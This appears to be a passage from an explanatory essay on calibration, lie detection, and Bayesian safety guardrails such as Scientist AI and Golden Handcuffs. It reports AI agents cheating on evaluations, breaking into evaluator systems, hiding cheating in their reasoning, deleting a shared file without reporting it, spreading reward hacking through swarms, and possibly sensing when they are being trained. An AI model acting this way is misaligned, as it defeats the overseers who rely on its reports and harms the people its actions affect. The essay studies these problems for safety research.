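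Even if the test includes such a case, it will barely affect an average. If one answer in a million is wrong instead of right and the stated confidence stays the same, the expected calibration error changes by at most one part in a million. The maximum calibration error does not help much, because the wrong answer shares its bin with many others. In a bin of 500,000 answers, it shifts the gap between confidence and accuracy by two parts in a million. Both measures also give the same weight to a fatal error as to a trivial one.

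These figures assume that the system treats test queries like any others. If it can recognise a test, it can report honestly for as long as the test lasts, so a larger test is no more likely to catch it. Good calibration would then accurately reflect how the system behaves when tested, but it would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Proper scoring rules do not remove this problem. Suppose a system believes a program has a 5% chance of being secure. Its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.0475 if it reports 5% and 0.8575 if it reports 95%. A system that wants only a good score should therefore report 5%. But if getting the program accepted adds 10 to the system's utility and each point of Brier score subtracts 1, lying loses it an expected 0.81 and gains it up to 10. And if nobody ever finds out whether the program was secure, the report can't be scored, so lying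 brings no scoring penalty.

Training with a proper scoring rule rewards honest reports during training. This is useful for systems whose errors are unintentional, and it may also encourage a general habit of accurate reporting. But the mathematics shows only that honest reports get the best expected score, not that a trained system will keep seeking that score when it conflicts with other goals.

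### Looking for lies

Unlike a system that is ignorant of a flaw, one that deliberately conceals it has to represent it somewhere. Even if the system's stated confidence is false, the network's activations (the numbers its units produce as it processes text) may still reveal what it has worked out.

A probe is a small classifier trained on those activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability. Burns and colleagues (2022) and Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built classifiers that use activations to separate true statements from false ones. A probe can find only what the network represents, so it may be more useful for detecting deception than for detecting the wrong goal in CoinRun, where the agent seems not to have represented the coin. A probe may also learn an accidental feature of its training examples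 and then do worse on other questions, as a similar classifier did in the tests of semantic entropy.

A user of a commercial chatbot usually cannot see its activations. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) therefore developed a lie detector that needs only the chatbot's answers. Chan was at Cambridge, and Yarin Gal was a co-author. To separate lies from honest mistakes, they count a false answer as a lie only if the model answers the same question correctly under ordinary conditions.

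1. After a suspected lie, ask the model a fixed yes-or-no question that has nothing to do with it.
2. Return the conversation to the point just after the suspected lie and ask the next question, until the model has answered all 48.
3. Feed the answers into a simple classifier, which calculates the probability that the original statement was a lie.

The classifier learned from cases in which researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to lie about facts. It was highly accurate, and without retraining it also worked on other models, on models trained to lie, and on lies told in pursuit of a goal, such as making a sale. Even questions with no clear answer helped it detect lies. Asking the model directly was much less reliable, because GPT-3.5 maintained its lies more than 80% of the time.

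Pacchiardi and colleagues do not fully understand why the detector works so widely, so it is hard to predict when it will fail. They did not test it on lies that a model learned to tell as a by-product of reinforcement learning. They can also confirm a lie only if the model answers honestly in some other setting, so they would classify a model as ignorant if it gave the same false answer everywhere.

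Uncertainty methods can help developers judge how far to trust a lie detector, whose raw output can be badly misleading. Suppose a detector flags 90% of lies and 1% of honest answers. A flagged answer has a 99% chance of being a lie if half of all answers are lies, but only a 0.9% chance if one answer in 10,000 is a lie. Developers can correct for this with Bayes' rule if they know how common lies are and how often the detector catches them. Researchers can measure the detection rate on lies they elicit on purpose, but they may have no confirmed examples of a more capable system's strategic lies to measure it on.

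### Cheating by leading models

Some tests in 2026 confirmed that AI agents cheat, though not necessarily that they are deceptively aligned. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules, and a language model reviewed the records for violations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less.

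When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, they did not reliably admit to trying to cheat, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would break the rules and then took it anyway. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions before carrying them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

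A model's low confidence could have given warning of some of this behaviour. One task was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. A well-calibrated model should have become steadily less confident of solving it within the rules, a good reason to stop and tell someone. Instead, the model tried to get into AISI's systems from outside and set off a security alert. AISI also thinks some models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed, and a model that was unsure about a rule could have asked. But uncertainty about facts does not explain why a model that had identified a prohibition then ignored it.

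Some models cheat far more often than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The differences suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But an agent with a low average can still cheat often in one scenario. If it cheats in 20% of runs in that scenario and never in the other 24, its average is also 0.8%.

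Faisal describes a case where an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. If the agent did not know whether anyone needed the file, it failed to act on epistemic uncertainty, and a rule to ask before deleting anything doubtful would have prevented the deletion. If it knew the file was needed and deleted it anyway, its uncertainty was low and the fault lay in its priorities. The deletion looks the same in both cases, so the outcome alone does not show which remedy would work.

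To measure cheating better and to check a cheating detector's calibration, researchers need cases in which they know for certain whether an agent cheated. Efroni (2026) points out that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* builds opportunities to cheat into computing tasks in a way that lets researchers detect when an agent takes one. NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm the successful cheating it found in old test records, but warns that it may have missed other cases.

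Using several agents to check one another does not necessarily help. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with no record of anyone else's work, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Agents that have read one another's work are no longer independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that the work is sound. To use disagreement as a warning, a developer would have to keep the agents apart until each has answered.

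## Can Bayesian reasoning give a safety guarantee?

Disagreement between networks or agents can warn of a problem, but it doesn't limit how likely the problem is. Some researchers want a stronger safeguard that calculates an upper bound on the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the bound is too high. They use the same mathematics as the Cambridge group, but most of this work comes from elsewhere. Its leading advocate is Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal. The other main source of this work is the theory of universal Bayesian agents, idealised agents whose prior covers every environment a computer program could describe. Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, has co-written papers of both kinds.

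In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a research programme called guaranteed safe AI. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes its three components. A world model predicts an action's consequences, a safety specification defines unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier checks the action against the specification. For a crane, the world model could be the physics of a swinging load. Nobody has a comparable model for an AI agent that works on the internet, so Bengio and colleagues use a posterior over many possible models.

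### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence with agency, the ability to pursue goals in the world. They propose a system called Scientist AI that would be highly intelligent but have no goals. One part generates theories to explain the data, and the other answers questions by calculating probabilities from those theories. Before an AI agent ran code on a hospital's computers, for example, Scientist AI could estimate the probability that the code would erase patients' records, and separate software would block the action if the risk was too high. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

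Even a system that only answers questions can influence events, as when a forecast that a candidate will win changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking Scientist AI to predict what would happen in a world where it does not exist or has no effect. This removes any benefit from making a forecast come true, but the forecast may then be wrong in the real world, where people read it.

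They also argue that more computing power would make Scientist AI safer, because its training objective has a single best solution, the correct conditional probabilities. A more capable agent, by contrast, may get better at exploiting flaws in its objective. However, more computing power can bring the system closer to the posterior implied by its prior and data, but it cannot correct a bad prior. In the experiments on image classifiers, closer approximations to the posterior sometimes gave worse predictions.

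### The most worrying plausible theory

To decide whether to block an action, the software needs an estimate of the risk. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues imagines a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. If the members average their estimates, they may outvote the one who is right. If they always accept the highest estimate, any far-fetched theory can block anything. The paper's compromise is to choose the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm:

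cautious theory = the τ that maximises P(τ | D) × P(harm | x, τ, D)

Here D is the data and x is the proposed action with its context. Suppose there are three theories.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.156, which is the average risk under the posterior predictive distribution. Theory C has the largest product, so the cautious estimate is 0.9. With a limit of 0.2, the average would allow the action and the cautious rule would block it.

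The guarantee rests on a result that the paper calls true theory dominance. If the observations are independent draws from one source, and the prior gives the true theory some probability, its posterior tends to 1 as data accumulate. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the evidence for "70%" over "50%" reaches about 100 to 1 after some 56 tosses. From some point on, the true theory is always the most probable one. The cautious theory has at least as large a product as the true theory, and now has no larger a posterior, so its harm probability must be at least as high:

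P(harm | x, true theory, D) ≤ P(harm | x, cautious theory, D)

The proof does not show when that point arrives. If the posteriors of A, B and C were 0.65, 0.3 and 0.05, B would have the largest product and the estimate would be 0.2. If C were true, the real risk would be 0.9, and nobody relying on the guardrail would know the bound had failed. More evidence can also make the rule less cautious. If A is true and the posteriors reach 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, A has the largest product and the estimate falls to 0.01.

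The result also requires every theory to imply a different distribution of data. As with the two goals in CoinRun, we cannot use data to tell apart theories that differ only about a situation that never comes up. This restriction is serious for catastrophes, because the observation that would tell the theories apart may be the catastrophe itself.

### When actions change the data

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound that holds even if the true theory never becomes the most probable one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior. If the prior is one third and δ is 5%, the posterior stays above about 1.7% with at least 95% probability.

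The guardrail can therefore keep a list of theories that are still credible. It ranks theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays on the list throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is on the list, the real risk is no higher than the highest probability of harm given by any listed theory.

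In the three-theory example, α = 0.2 keeps A and B but drops C, so the estimate is 0.2. To get the 95% guarantee with a prior of one third, α must be below about 0.017, which keeps all three theories and raises the estimate to 0.9. With 1,024 equally likely theories, α would have to be below 0.00005, so a theory with a tiny posterior could block an action.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden pattern determines which features raise the average payout. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible patterns as equally likely and learns from the payouts. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. Otherwise, the game ends after 25 pulls. The levers that pay best are therefore also the most dangerous, much as a company's profits can conflict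 with safety.

Over 10,000 games, the list-based rule with a very small α blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The average-risk guardrail had no explosions when the permitted risk was low. The experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious rules to the average, even though conditions favoured them because the true pattern was certain to be among the agent's hypotheses.

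A third guardrail was given the true pattern, and explosions were still common when it permitted a risk of up to 10% per pull. If every pull carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls would be 93%. A guardrail that limits the risk of each action can therefore still allow a high risk over a long series of actions.

### Tampering with the record of harm

The system learns what is harmful from recorded cases, and an agent may be able to tamper with the records. Suppose a sensor in a factory logs chemical leaks. One theory predicts when leaks happen, and another predicts when the sensor logs them. While the sensor works, both theories make the same predictions, so the data don't change their relative probabilities from the prior. If the agent disconnects the sensor and a leak goes unrecorded, the data favour the second theory, just when the system needs the first to recognise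 the harm.

Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough α will probably keep both theories on the list until the sensor first fails. If tampering also counts as harm under the theory about real leaks, the guardrail can block the first attempt. It has to stop that attempt because successful tampering starts to corrupt the evidence.

Their other open problems include approximating the posterior and finding the cautious theory quickly enough to check each action. A complete theory of the world may also be too large to use, so they would like bounds that need only partial explanations. If a neural network estimates the risk, an agent may learn to find the network's mistakes. Suppose the network wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000. If its mistakes are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 different harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

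### Could the predictor itself be dangerous?

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. A year later its researchers published a formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines whether training could accidentally produce a predictor that understates risks to bring about some outcome, as in deceptive alignment.

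They propose two precautions. The first is to rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. If an article states that a drug is safe, the data record only that its author wrote this. Whether the drug is safe becomes a separate hypothesis, so the system has to estimate the truth instead of imitating what people write. The second is never to reward the predictor for the effects of its predictions. This rules out training on users' approval, which LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* blames for chatbots' tendency to flatter. It also rules out choosing between versions of the predictor by their accuracy after release, because a version could do well by making the world easier to predict.

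The main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group untrained predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

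The theorem follows easily from these definitions, so the safety argument depends on the reasons for thinking C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards harm, and R to be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only a fraction 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of predictors would make all 10,000.

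They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the example is reassuring almost entirely because it does assume independence. If a single false belief caused all 10,000 errors, such as the belief that cutting a user off from friends is harmless, the fraction could be as high as 1%. The reward models in the Google experiment shared an error of this kind when they all overrated long summaries.

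Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could show R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none would not prove that R is small. The argument also excludes misuse by people and harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The paper sets requirements for rewriting the training data but doesn't give a finished method.

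The guardrail in this design withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. Small increases could still add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds by 0.1, the odds of harm would grow about 22,000-fold, from one in a million to roughly 2%. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget but leave the details to later work.

### What LawZero has built

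LawZero had not demonstrated a working product by November 2026. That month, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to show its first products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropic donors. In July 2026, Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero said it would use to train and test core components of Scientist AI. In September, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany.

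In one of LawZero's experiments on existing language models, described on its research page, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers switched off some of their activations, as dropout does, or added random noise to them. The models could also learn to tell the two apart. Developers use dropout mainly in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use such signals to recognise that it is being trained. The experiment is relevant to deception, but it does not test the proposed predictor.

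Another paper, *AI Safety* (2026), gives Scientist AI a more limited role. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the predictor would estimate the consequences and other software would compare them with safety thresholds. Partly independent controls would then check the action, so safety would not depend on a single posterior.

### Golden Handcuffs

A guardrail requires a second system that is safer than the agent. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) instead make the agent itself wary of anything new. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a universal prior. This prior includes every environment a program can simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Such an agent might discover a new form of reward hacking.

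In their version, the real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from change and a great deal to lose. In familiar conditions, experience has made the loss look very unlikely. But the prior also includes programs in which everything goes well until some new event happens, after which every reward is −L. Past data cannot rule these programs out before the event. If they have a combined probability p when it happens, the agent's expected reward is at most

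1 − (L + 1)p

With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% lowers this to −1. At that point the agent passes control to a mentor, which can be a person or a trusted AI system. The agent also lets a mentor take over at random times so it can learn from what the mentor does. The chance of such a takeover starting is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million.

On capability, Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the share of steps at which the agent can expect noticeably less reward than its best mentor tends to zero. Their safety theorem covers any event that a program can recognise from the record of what has happened. If the shortest such program is K bits long and L is at least 2^(K + c), where c is a fixed constant, the reward-maximising part of the agent will never cause that event before a mentor has. Nobody has to list the possible catastrophes in advance, which is an advantage over a guardrail that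 needs a definition of harm.

However, each extra bit needed to describe an event doubles the required L. For a 100-bit description, about as much information as 12 characters of text, L must exceed 10³⁰. The paper's upper limit on the number of times the agent calls a mentor for safety is proportional to L, so it would allow more than 10³⁰ calls. The real number might be much lower, but the theorem does not guarantee that an agent can be both safe from complicated catastrophes and useful within a realistic time.

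The agent also cannot be built as described. To calculate its expected reward, it would have to consider every program consistent with its experience, and no general method can determine whether a running program will ever produce its next output. Cohen and Marcus Hutter showed in 2020 how to adjust the prior to guard only against events that a program can recognise quickly, but the resulting algorithm is still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate the agent, since these networks also seem to favour simple explanations. Nobody yet knows whether the guarantees would hold for such an approximation.

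Because the agent treats all novelty as dangerous, it also avoids useful things that have never been done. If no mentor can design a battery better than the current best, the agent may never be allowed to design one either. More adventurous mentors would help, but the safety result depends on how well the mentors act, and they may have to take over in situations that the agent created. The agent might also build a successor without its restrictions, and a mentor who took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

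### The choice of prior and the definition of harm

All these bounds can fail if the model is misspecified, because limiting the risk under a false theory does not limit the real risk. A universal prior makes misspecification less likely by including every computable environment, but it gives each one very little weight. If the shortest program for the true environment has 1,000 bits, that environment's prior probability is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The α in the list-based rule must be smaller still, so almost any theory that the data have not ruled out can block an action. A narrower prior would make the bound more useful, but it would also be more likely to exclude the true environment.

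The choice of universal prior matters too. Ebtekar and Cohen cite work by Jan Leike and Hutter showing that AIXI may never learn to act well if its prior makes it expect to lose too much reward by exploring. Mentors partly solve this problem by exploring for the agent, provided they know what is safe.

Golden Handcuffs avoids defining harm, but Scientist AI's guardrail needs a definition. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition that could withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem. They think an imperfect one is enough for a guardrail, because nothing in the predictor's training rewards it for exploiting gaps in the definition. However, an agent whose actions the guardrail checks may still have an incentive to find those gaps.

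They also propose keeping several interpretations of "harm" in the posterior. Suppose a hospital tells its system not to harm patients. The system assigns a probability of 0.7 to the interpretation that only physical injury counts as harm, and 0.3 to the interpretation that revealing private records counts too. An action that is certain to reveal records but injures nobody then has an average probability of harm of 0.3, so a 5% limit would block it. This works only if at least one plausible interpretation covers the harm.

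The guardrail compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it, and the safety argument assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. But withholding an urgent diagnosis is itself risky, and Bengio and colleagues leave such cases to a separate analysis.
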